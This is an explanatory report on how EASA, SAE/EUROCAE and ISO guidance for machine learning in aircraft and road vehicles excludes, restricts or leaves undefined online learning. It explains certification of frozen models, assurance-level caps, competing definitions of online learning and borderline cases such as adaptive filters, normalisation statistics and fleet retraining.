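# How aviation and automotive AI guidance restricts or excludes online learning

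## How safety approval works and why learning in service does not fit it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples when nobody can write out complete rules for a task, such as recognising an object in a camera image. Engineers adjust the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs match a large collection of recorded cases. Manufacturers have begun to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic management and road vehicles. In almost all of these products, engineers stop adjusting the parameters before the product goes into service. With online learning, the deployed model keeps changing its own parameters using data from operation, without separate approval of each change.

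Regulators and standards committees designed their safety methods for products that do not change after approval, which makes online learning difficult for them to handle. Some of their newer documents on machine learning exclude online learning from their scope, others forbid it, and a few discuss it without reaching a conclusion.

### What a trained model is

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a machine learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. The parameters are numbers, and a neural network may have millions of them, mostly weights on the connections between its nodes. The model can be written as $y = f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ is the whole set of parameters. For example, $x$ could be a camera image and $y$ the position of a runway in that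 image.

Training is the search for a good $\theta$. In supervised learning, the commonest kind, the engineers start with $N$ images $x_i$ that people have already labelled with the right answers $y_i$, and an algorithm looks for the parameters that make the average error smallest:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the cost function, which expresses the gap between the model's output and the label as a number. Inference happens after training, when the model computes an output for a new image. It does not require any change to $\theta$, so a model that only infers is a fixed calculation.

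EASA works through a real case, a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean. The system is designed for small private aircraft flying in daylight and clear weather, and its only external sensor is one forward-looking camera. It finds hard-surface runways in the image and, once the pilot has chosen one and begun the descent, shows how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the proper approach path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. The neural network only finds the runway in the image and works out the runway's geometry from a cropped part of that image. Conventional software does the filtering, tracking and monitoring, and the pilot flies the landing.

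Engineers measure such a network on a test set of images that were not used in training. They can calculate what share of the runways it reports are real (precision), what share of the real runways it finds (recall), and how closely the box it draws matches the true outline. These figures apply only to the particular $\theta$ that was tested. Changing the parameters produces a different function, which would need to be measured again.

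### What an authority approves

An aviation authority approves a neural network only as part of an aircraft, a piece of equipment or a change to an air traffic system, based on evidence the applicant supplies. For cars, an authority grants type approval in the European Union, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Independent assessors often review the car's safety argument under either system.

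Test hours alone cannot provide the evidence needed for approval. For large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Software also does not wear out, so when it fails, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or code. Authorities therefore examine how the developer worked. Development assurance means the planned activities, such as reviews, tests and traceability records, that give confidence that the developer has found and corrected such mistakes.

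For ordinary software, the developer can trace each line of code to a requirement and show that tests have exercised it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes why neither method works for neural networks. An individual weight can't be traced to a requirement. And because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, a single test case can produce 100% coverage, so coverage doesn't show how thorough the testing was. The joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, had already raised these problems in a 2021 statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The statement compares existing development standards with the way engineers build learned models and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concludes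 that the traditional methods are not enough on their own.

EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data, the training and the verification of the learned model. The applicant must show that the data represent the conditions of use, that the model performs well on unseen data, and that the version running on the aircraft's processor behaves like the version that came out of training. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that a regulator might ask an applicant how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the validation evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will notice declining performance or drifting data after deployment.

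The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already agreed on the form of such evidence for one small function. Collins Aerospace built a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company's submission described the network's design and intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded an agreed method of compliance in an Issue Paper, a document the FAA uses to settle a novel question for a particular project.

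### Assurance levels

Collins chose that function partly because its failure could do little harm. Authorities expect more rigour where a failure could do more harm, and the assurance level indicates how much they expect. Aircraft use the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, which is the altitude adviser's level.

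The runway detector is a harder case. In EASA's worked example, it can contribute to failures graded as high as hazardous, which would ordinarily require level B. But EASA states in the same concept paper that it will at first accept supervised learning only where the AI parts of a system contain no level A or B items. It also does not allow developers to lower the level of individual items inside those parts. A designer would have to lower the detector's required level through changes elsewhere in the aircraft, perhaps by adding an independent check on the guidance, or give the detector a less critical role.

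Carmakers grade hazards using the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from the standard ISO 26262. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could still control it. A steering motor that turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed scores highest on all three, which makes it ASIL D, the most demanding level. One grade lower on any of the three would make it ASIL C. Industrial machinery has its own scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

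Ground systems for air traffic have two more scales, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the strictest level. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft of a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, puts the ceiling for learned models at DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. EASA also stops at DAL C, but it excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2, so the draft standard allows learned models at one level stricter than the regulator does for ground systems.

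### One version, one body of evidence

Approval of conventional software applies to an identified version. The developer gives the software a part number, keeps it under configuration control, and files reviews and test results that refer only to that version. If the developer changes the code, the old approval does not cover the new version, and an engineer has to work out which parts of the evidence the change has undermined and redo them.

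The same arrangement applies to learned models. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA's guidance focuses on a static, configuration-controlled inference model, and that even changing the hardware under an unchanged model requires a new impact analysis. SAE International and EUROCAE state in their slides that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have a list of known open problems, but there is no third status for a model that is still changing.

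Suppose the runway detector kept learning on each aircraft. A flying school buys ten aircraft, all with the parameters in the approval file. Each approach provides new images and, where the airfield has an instrument landing system or the satellite signal is good, a reference position that the learning algorithm can use to compute an error and adjust the weights. After one winter, the detector that flies mostly to a field with snow along the runway edges has different parameters from the one that flies to a sun-bleached strip in the south. Neither set has been tested on the images used for approval. The precision and recall figures in the file still describe the original parameters, which no aircraft in the fleet now uses. Ten units with the same part number may give ten different outputs for the same runway. A mechanic who replaces a faulty unit changes how the aircraft behaves, and an accident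 investigator has to recover the parameters as they were at the moment of the accident. If the satellite position at one field was slightly off all winter, the detector there has learned the offset. Online learning could fit a model to conditions its developer never sampled, so some of the ten detectors may well be better than the original, but the approval evidence no longer applies to them and nobody has the evidence to tell which are better.

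### The documents and their legal force

Most of the relevant guidance comes from a handful of bodies, and the documents differ a good deal in standing.

| Document | Issuing body | Domain | Date | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 01 | EASA | Aviation, AI that assists people | December 2021 | Followed by Issue 02 | None of its own |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | EASA | Aviation, adding human-AI teaming | March 2024 | Published | None of its own; EASA can apply it in a single project |
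| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | Aviation, adding advanced automation | 3 June 2026 | Consultation draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | None |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Aviation | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | None before adoption |
| AIR6988 / ER-022, statement of concerns | SAE and EUROCAE | Aircraft and air traffic systems | April 2021 | Published | Information only |
| AIR6987 / ER-027, taxonomy | SAE and EUROCAE | Aircraft and air traffic systems | December 2024 | Published | Information only |
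| ARP6983 / ED-324 | SAE and EUROCAE | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Target 31 December 2026 | Draft | Voluntary; regulators may later recognise it |
| Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | FAA | Aviation | 2024 | Published | Strategy, not a rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Road vehicles | 2024 | Published | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | Functional safety in any industry | 2024 | Published | Information only |

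A concept paper is an agency's early account of what it expects to ask for. EASA called Issue 01 its "first usable guidance" and says Issue 02 is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper's objectives can still affect an applicant if EASA refers to them in a Certification Review Item, the record in which the agency and the applicant settle how a particular product will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already used the paper this way with several manufacturers. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for ten weeks of comment, is further from having any force. It adds material on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

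A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft of regulatory text that EASA publishes for comment. The Union's legislators and the Commission adopt the aviation regulations, which bind everyone. Below these, EASA issues technical specifications, guidance material and acceptable means of compliance, which are recognised ways to meet a rule that an applicant may replace with equally good ones. NPA 2025-07 belongs to this lower layer. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Its full title, given in the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that means of compliance and guidance material come with it. The proposal is the first step of the rulemaking. A second notice, planned for 2026, is to apply the specifications to each branch of aviation, according to Unmanned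 Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The regulations that EASA lists for amendment in its terms of reference range from pilot licensing to aerodromes.

An engineering committee writes a recommended practice, and companies follow it by choice. It carries more authority when a regulator names it as an acceptable means of compliance, as the FAA and EASA have both done with DO-178C. The committee behind ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe) hopes for the same. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, wrote that the group was preparing process guidance with a view to endorsement by the civil aviation regulators. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The target date was June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now gives 31 December 2026. The title has also become milder, changing from "process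 standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "considerations" on the working group's page. The committee's two finished documents are information reports and place no duties on anyone. One of them, the taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), states explicitly that it is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

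ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes when an industry wants something quickly and a full international standard would take too long. It can contain requirements, and a carmaker can claim to meet them, but ISO has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. A technical report such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains information but no requirements, so strictly speaking nobody can comply with it. A document with requirements may follow, since ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software, lists a draft ISO 22440 under the same title as the technical report. For road vehicles, the legally binding rules are national and United Nations vehicle regulations.

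None of the ten documents in the table is binding law on online learning. The Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since August 2024, but it applies to aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's attempt to give that amendment technical content. A manufacturer that proposed a runway detector that learns in flight would not violate any of these texts. It would still have to meet the general requirement that equipment perform as intended in all the conditions it can be expected to encounter, and there is no agreed method for showing that such a detector does.

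## What counts as online learning, and what counts as excluding it

A runway detector that adjusts its own weights after every approach is an example of online learning. It is harder to classify cameras that recalibrate themselves, navigation filters that carry estimates forward from one second to the next, and models whose next version is trained on recordings from customers' cars. To tell whether a guidance document covers such a product, an applicant needs to know what "online learning" means in that document, and whether the document forbids it or only leaves it out of scope.

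### Three definitions

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02 of the concept paper) defines online learning in its glossary as learning during operations, where the model's parameters change continuously in response to data acquired during those operations. It lists continual learning and adaptive learning as synonyms. In offline learning, the model is frozen by the end of development.

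*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the international vocabulary standard for AI, uses the term continuous learning, with continual learning and lifelong learning as synonyms. It defines this as ongoing "incremental training of an AI system" during the operation phase of the system's life cycle.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee also has a taxonomy, which EUROCAE (2024) says is meant to give the aviation industry a common language for AI. SAE International describes it as a classification of AI techniques, particularly supervised learning. The committee had already distinguished offline from online learning in 2021, in the scope note to its statement of concerns. According to that note, offline learning trains models on historical data in a dedicated environment, and developers switch the learning off when they put the trained model into a production system.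 An online system continues "to learn and adapt its operation while in production".

| | EASA, Issue 02 | ISO/IEC 22989 | SAE International and EUROCAE, statement of concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Online learning | Continuous learning | Online learning |
| What changes | The parameters of the machine learning model | The AI system, through incremental training | What the system has learned, and its operation |
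| When | Continuously, during operations | On an ongoing basis, in the operation phase | While the system is in production |
| Who approves a change | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for online learning; changes made offline enter service only as a new version |

EASA's definition is the narrowest of these and the easiest to check. An engineer can compare the parameters in a unit that has flown for a year with those in the approval file. If any differ and nobody has loaded an update, either the unit has been learning or its memory has failed. The SAE and EUROCAE wording is wider, because a system can adapt its operation without changing its parameters. The ISO/IEC definition requires training but refers to the AI system as a whole, which may contain parts that EASA would not call a machine learning model.

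The word "continuously" in EASA's definition makes it unclear whether periodic retraining counts as online learning. A detector that stored a week of approaches and retrained itself in the hangar every Sunday night would not be learning continuously in the ordinary sense, but it would be learning on an ongoing basis, as ISO/IEC's definition requires. The difference would be unlikely to help an applicant seeking certification, because EASA separately limits its guidance to models that are frozen at the time of approval, which excludes this detector.

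None of the definitions specifies who approves a change to the model, which is what matters most to a safety authority. The SAE and EUROCAE note comes closest, because it requires a changed model to go back into production as a new version, and in aviation a new version needs its own evidence. For approval purposes, the definition of online learning therefore has to include that the model changes without separate approval for each change.

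### Parameters and memory

One common form of online learning is a small correction after each new example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f(x_t;\theta_t),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's input at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the correct answer for that input from whatever source is available, such as the instrument landing system at the flying school's airfield. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update moves the parameters $\theta$ in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In a frozen model, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$ for every input.

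A frozen model can still have a memory. Many systems compute

$$\hat y_t = f(x_t, s_t;\theta), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t;\theta)$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the output and $s_t$ is a stored state that carries information from earlier inputs. Recurrent neural networks work this way. Such a network may give two different outputs for the same image, depending on the images that came before it, while its weights never move. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model is learning.

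The line between $\theta$ and $s$ is partly a convention, since a programmer could store the weights in $s$ and call the learning rule $g$. EASA's definition of a model helps because it describes parameters as the numbers that training determines. If those numbers change during operation, the model is learning, wherever they are stored.

### Retraining, reinforcement learning and adaptation

Retraining often uses data from service, so people sometimes confuse it with online learning. ISO/IEC gives retraining its own subclause. In the SAE and EUROCAE note, the production system may collect data, but any further learning happens in the separate learning environment, and the result returns to service as a new version. Even a developer that released a retrained model every month, with an approval each time, would be learning offline.

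Reinforcement learning can be offline or online, even though the agent learns by acting. EASA describes it as a process in which an agent receives positive or negative rewards according to the effect of its actions on the environment, and the model's parameters change through trial and error. EASA classifies it as a learning strategy, alongside supervised and unsupervised learning, and treats online or offline as a further characteristic of the process that can apply to any of the three. If a developer trains a controller to taxi an aircraft over a million simulated runs and then freezes it, the controller has learned offline, just as a detector trained on labelled photographs has. If the controller went on experimenting on real taxiways, it would be learning online. The flying school's runway detector would also be learning online, although its learning is supervised.

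The distinction matters because EASA excludes reinforcement learning and online learning from Issue 02 in separate clauses. Only the reinforcement learning clause excludes the simulator-trained taxi controller. The new material on reinforcement learning in EASA's Proposed Issue 03 does not by itself extend the guidance to a controller that learns in service.

Adaptation is the broadest of these ideas. EASA defines adaptivity as a system's ability to change its active feedback process to maintain performance despite failures, threats or a changing environment. It warns against confusing this with the ability to learn during operations. An autopilot that switches to a different set of control gains when an engine fails is adaptive, even if engineers calculated every gain in advance. Some adaptive flight controllers compute new gains in flight from measured errors, which brings them close to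 online learning even when they contain no neural network.

The word "adaptive" can also mislead anyone comparing EASA's two issues. Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, excludes "adaptive or online learning processes", while Issue 02 excludes only "online learning processes". The shorter wording still covers adaptive learning, because the Issue 02 glossary defines it as another name for online learning. In Issue 01, "adaptive" most naturally describes the learning process, so the exclusion does not extend to adaptive systems in general. In Issue 02, EASA expects an AI-based system that works in a team with a person to need adaptivity, along with communication, situation representation and transparency.

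### Hard cases

A Kalman filter is not online learning. It is a standard algorithm for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, and an aircraft might use one to smooth the runway's position from one camera frame to the next. In the simplest case the filter computes

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + K\,(z - p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured one and $K$ is a gain between 0 and 1. If the prediction is 100 metres, the measurement is 110 metres and $K$ is 0.2, the new estimate is 102 metres. The estimate changes all the time, but in a linear filter $K$ depends on noise levels and a motion model that engineers chose beforehand, so they can calculate the gains before the flight. Some versions re-estimate the noise levels in flight. That makes the system adaptive, but it contains no trained model whose parameters could change, and developers can treat the filter as conventional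 software.

A self-calibrating camera also doesn't count as online learning if the neural network behind it keeps its weights. The camera estimates a few physical quantities, such as the angle at which a mechanic mounted it, and uses them to correct the image. Every image the network receives then depends on the calibration, and an error of one degree shifts an object two kilometres away by about 35 metres. The developer would therefore need to limit how far the correction can go and test the network over that whole range. If the camera instead corrects itself by adjusting the network's weights, it does count as online learning.

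Normalisation is more contentious. Many neural networks rescale their internal signals so that they stay within a convenient range:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The training software records a typical mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for each signal, and a frozen model keeps using them. Some engineers let the deployed model recompute them from the images it processes, which can help when the light or weather differs from the training data. For example, if a signal related to brightness had a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1 in training, a value of 0.6 is two spreads above the mean and becomes +2. If the recomputed mean is 0.7 after a snowy winter and the spread is still 0.1, the same value becomes −1. In many networks the next step sets negative values to zero, so a signal that was strong before the update disappears.

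If the model keeps the new statistics, this counts as online learning, because training determined $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the output depends on them, and nobody tested the model with the new values. This is so even though no cost function or gradient is involved and common software libraries store these statistics separately from the trainable weights. If a network instead computes its statistics from the current image alone and then discards them, it always gives the same answer for the same image, so the calculation is part of inference and the model is frozen.

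Switching among several approved models is not online learning either. A car might carry one pedestrian detector for daylight, one for night and one for heavy rain. All three sets of parameters are fixed, and the developer has tested each one. The developer must also show that the selector picks the right detector and that nothing goes wrong during the six possible changes from one detector to another. But a selector can itself be a learned model. If it kept a running score of which detector had done best and changed its selections accordingly, it would be learning online even though the detectors stayed frozen.

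Whether learning from fleet data counts as online learning depends on what happens after training. A carmaker that gathers recordings from 100,000 vehicles, trains a new model at its own site and puts it through approval is retraining. The data come from service, but no vehicle changes its own model. Suppose instead that a server automatically trains on the day's recordings every night and sends new weights to every car by morning, without approval. The training still takes place in a separate environment, as the SAE and EUROCAE note requires of offline learning, and the model on each car stays fixed for a whole day. But operational data are changing the deployed model and nobody approves each change, so this is online learning if the fleet and the server are treated as one system. It would make little sense for the classification to depend on whether training runs in the car or in a data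 centre.

The definitions differ most on whether a language model that keeps notes is learning online. For example, a maintenance assistant might write a reminder after each job ("this operator's part numbers start with a letter") and read its reminders before the next one. Its weights do not change, so it does not learn online under EASA's definition. It does no incremental training, so it does not meet ISO/IEC's definition either. But SAE and EUROCAE describe online learning as continuing to learn and adapt operation while in production, which, on a plain reading, includes a system that improves with experience in this way.

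This is better classified as an adaptive system than as online learning, because the notes are part of the stored state $s$ and training never set them. That classification should offer little reassurance, since two units with different notes will answer the same question differently, a wrong note can mislead the assistant for months, and tests of the model with an empty notebook are weak evidence of how it behaves with a full one. The main practical advantage of notes over weight updates is that an engineer can read, limit or wipe them, whereas nobody can read a correction spread across millions of weights. EASA has not had to settle the point in Issue 02, because it classes generative AI based on large language models as hybrid AI, which the paper does not yet cover.

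A system that reallocates tasks with the pilot in real time is not learning online if it does so within fixed limits. EASA calls this collaboration, or Level 2B. The allocation scheme, which is the set of tasks that either the pilot or the system may take on, is fixed, but the allocation pattern, which is who has which task at a given moment, can change during the flight. In one of EASA's examples, the pilot and the system share a descent. The system controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot handles attitude and trim. The pilot might later take over speed as well. Reallocating tasks this way doesn't require changing any parameters, and the developer can list the permitted tasks in advance and test the handovers. A system that adjusted its weights to suit one captain's habit of taking over early would be learning online.

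### Four ways to keep online learning out

A guidance document can declare online learning outside its scope, forbid it, advise against it at higher assurance levels, or never mention it. These options have different consequences for an applicant and are easy to confuse.

A scope exclusion means that the document gives no guidance on the subject. EASA's clause in Issue 02 limits the guidelines to frozen models but does not address what an applicant may build. SAE International and EUROCAE were more explicit in 2021, writing that online learning was "not out of scope" for their committee, which would take it up only after publishing the statement of concerns and the related standard. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the first version of that standard will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning.

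A scope exclusion means that there is no ready-made method, and that following the document will not show that a learning system is safe. It does not mean that the authority would refuse such a system. The applicant can still propose another method and argue for it, at its own expense and with no assurance of success. Parts of the document may still be useful. EASA writes that the objectives in its chapter on trustworthiness analysis apply to all learning approaches, including reinforcement learning, which is outside the scope of Issue 02. A developer of a learning runway detector could reasonably begin with the same objectives, such as identifying the end users and describing the operating conditions, but the parts that assume a finished model would not help.

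A prohibition, by contrast, applies however good the evidence is. If a binding rule barred approved equipment from changing its own parameters, ten years of excellent test results would not make a learning detector acceptable. The applicant would have to freeze the model, or persuade the authority to change the rule or grant an exemption.

However, the force of a prohibition depends on the document that contains it. In slides on the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) say that the restriction to supervised offline learning "limits risk by preventing online learning". The standard is voluntary, so this would work as a prohibition only for companies that claim to follow it. Even if a regulator recognised the standard, that would only give frozen models an accepted route to approval, and learning models would need their own. The restriction would be stricter if an authority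 wrote it into the conditions for a particular product, because an applicant who had agreed to them could not switch learning on later without reopening the agreement.

Advice against using a technique at higher assurance levels is weaker than a prohibition but more informative than a scope exclusion. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has tables that grade software techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". Using AI to correct faults is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer may still use a technique with that grade, but must record the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

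An applicant can infer from such a table that the committee considered the technique and thought it too risky for demanding uses, and that anyone who wants to use it must justify it. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the same table makes no recommendation for or against AI fault correction, which is not an endorsement. Some advice also covers more than online learning. The ceiling in the SAE and EUROCAE draft, for instance, applies to every learned model, frozen or not, so it doesn't show how the committee would grade online learning at a lower level.

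A document that doesn't mention online learning supports the fewest inferences. Its writers may have thought the answer obvious, disagreed among themselves, or finished before anyone raised the question. A definition alone supports only slightly more. ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary standard that defines continuous learning, but that doesn't mean ISO and IEC consider the practice safe or unsafe.

Where guidance doesn't address online learning, an applicant has to rely on the general rules and on analogy. DO-178C, published in 2011, contains no method for learned models. It does provide for user-modifiable software, which an airline may change without a new review by the authority if the changes stay within limits set during the original approval. A developer might argue that learning within tested limits is similar. The analogy is not strong, because a person chooses each modification to user-modifiable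 software and knows what it is. An authority could therefore reject the argument.

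## EASA: models frozen at the time of approval

EASA has always limited its machine learning guidance to frozen models. In the concept paper, this limit is one of three items in a list, and EASA has since widened the other two. When EASA described its 2025 rule proposal to a trade publisher, it went further and called online learning "not permitted", but it did not cite a clause that forbids it.

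### The studies with Daedalean

The guidance grew partly out of two joint projects with Daedalean, the company behind the runway detector. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used that detector as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system for detecting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers the second project and summarises the first. According to the report, most of the first project's findings apply to all supervised learning, with particular attention to deep neural networks. That scope alone does not limit the work to frozen models, since supervised learning can also continue in service.

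The assumption of a frozen model enters through the W-shaped development process that the projects produced. Conventional aviation development follows a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down one side and verification working back up the other. The W adds a second V for the data and the training. The developer writes requirements for the learned component, prepares data sets for training, validation and evaluation, and decides which network designs to try and how to score them. The developer then alternates between training and validation until one model performs best, and evaluates that model on the test set. Next, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's processor and verifies the converted version's accuracy, running time and memory use. Finally, the developer confirms that the data were used correctly and match the requirements.

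Only one model passes from the training step to the later steps. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the model moves from the development computer to the aircraft, because converting a network for different hardware can change its results. They also warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set, or the guarantees about unseen data may no longer hold. A detector that changed its weights after every flight would return to the training step each time, and nobody on board could carry out the later steps.

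The second project dealt with conditions missing from the training data by detecting them. A monitor running beside the network flags any input that doesn't resemble the data for which the developer has evidence. If the training images contained no snow, the first snowy runway should set off the monitor. The network doesn't learn from the event, although the developer may later use the recording to train a new version.

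The report is not binding, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future certification, but it contributed directly to the guidance. EASA drafted the first concept paper during the second project, and Cima and colleagues write that the project and the paper benefited from each other. Guillaume Soudain of EASA is an author of the report and the named author of both issues of the concept paper.

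### One line in a list of three

EASA released a draft of Issue 01 for consultation in April 2021 and published the final text that December. Section C.1, on purpose and applicability, ends with three limits concerning the level of AI, the type of learning, and whether learning has stopped. Under the third, EASA covers offline learning "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes adaptive and online learning.

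The AI levels describe how much authority people give the system. At Level 1, the system assists, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B).

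Issue 02, from March 2024, contains the same list with two items broadened. A separate passage in each issue caps the assurance level.

| Limit | Issue 01 (December 2021) | Issue 02 (March 2024) | What Issue 02 promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI level | Level 1 only | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 "not yet" covered; a later document will address it |
| Type of learning | Supervised only | Supervised and unsupervised | Reinforcement learning in the next update |
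| Whether learning has stopped | Offline, model frozen at approval | The same | Nothing |
| Highest assurance level, supervised learning | DAL C, SWAL 3, AL 4 | The same | EASA will revisit it with experience |
| Highest assurance level, unsupervised learning | Outside the guidance | DAL D, SWAL 4, AL 5 | EASA will revisit it with experience |

EASA tends to lift the limits in these papers one issue later than it first plans. The consultation draft of Issue 02, from February 2023, still covered only supervised learning, and EASA promised to add unsupervised and reinforcement learning in the next release. That release, the final Issue 02, contained a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled data, but EASA postponed reinforcement learning to the following update.

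EASA has never promised that later issues of its paper will cover online learning. It says they will add techniques until they cover the whole diagram of AI near the front of the paper. But that diagram sorts AI by method, into machine learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, statistical approaches and hybrids of these. A model's method is separate from whether it keeps learning after approval, so EASA could cover every box in the diagram without covering online learning.

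EASA states the limit without giving a reason, but its definition of learning assurance suggests one. The developer must show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected" and that the result meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. A developer can hardly show this while the process is still running.

The same three lines set this limit for air traffic control, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection, so a radar that detects birds near a runway has to be frozen just as a landing aid does if its developer wants to use the guidance. In most of the concept paper, EASA adjusts the number of objectives to the assurance level, but it excludes systems that keep learning regardless of whether a failure would have minor effects or could destroy the aircraft. The only onboard equipment the limit does not affect is equipment outside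 the guidance altogether, which no rule requires and whose malfunction would not reduce safety, such as a film recommender in a seat-back screen.

For ground systems, "the time of approval" could mean more than one moment. When EASA published Issue 01, European rules had no separate approval for air traffic equipment. The authority approved a complete change to the provider's system, including procedures, staff, hardware and software. Regulations adopted in 2023 added certification for some equipment and declarations or statements of compliance for other equipment. A developer might therefore have to freeze a model when EASA certifies the equipment, when the equipment's maker declares that it complies, or when the authority approves the change that brings it into use. EASA does not specify which, so a developer who wanted to tune a model on site before it went live would need to ask.

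### The caps on assurance level

The caps differ in form from the three applicability limits. In Issue 01, EASA only "anticipates a limitation" for supervised models at the higher assurance levels. Twenty-seven months later, in Issue 02, it writes that it "will initially accept only" applications below those levels. The levels are the same in both issues, but EASA states the caps more firmly in Issue 02.

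The cap is tighter for unsupervised learning, leaving only the lowest level in each domain that still has a safety effect. A model that grouped unlabelled engine vibration records could support a function whose failure would be minor, but not one whose failure would be more serious. EASA explains that the expected means of compliance are less mature for this type of learning, and gives the example of generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

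The cap limits what EASA will accept, whereas the frozen-model limit only defines what the guidance covers. For example, a frozen runway detector at level B meets all three applicability limits, but it is above the cap, so EASA will not accept it for now. EASA has said that experience with AI in operation could change this. A runway detector at level D that keeps learning is below the cap, but the paper contains no method for showing that it is safe, and EASA has not said what could change that.

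Both limits can become binding in a particular project. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, wrote in the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. EASA writes special conditions for products with design features that the ordinary certification specifications did not foresee, and applicants have to meet them. If EASA wrote the frozen-model limit into a special condition, the product it covered could not learn in service.

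Ky's remark also suggests that drafts matter before they are final. In May 2023 the second of those two papers was the consultation version of Issue 02, which was three months old and still ten months from being final. An applicant with a project under way has good reason to read the draft of Issue 03 closely.

### Proposed Issue 03

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under the 2023 roadmap and says it completes the roadmap's technical scope. The paper adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 automation and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit facts and rules). EASA's announcement does not mention online learning.

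*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post on mefby's personal blog, gives a fuller account of the opening chapters. It reports that the 239-page draft also adds large language models and a new Level 0 for systems that analyse data in the background. The post does not mention online learning either, but this is weak evidence because it covers only the foreword and introduction, and the frozen-model line in both earlier issues comes later, in section C.1. Neither account establishes whether EASA has kept, reworded or dropped the line, so an applicant would need to check section C.1 of the draft.

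EASA has probably kept the exclusion of online learning. Admitting models that learn in service would be a larger change than adding symbolic AI, so EASA would probably have listed it among the additions. The addition of reinforcement learning does not indicate that online learning is now admitted, because both earlier issues excluded the two separately.

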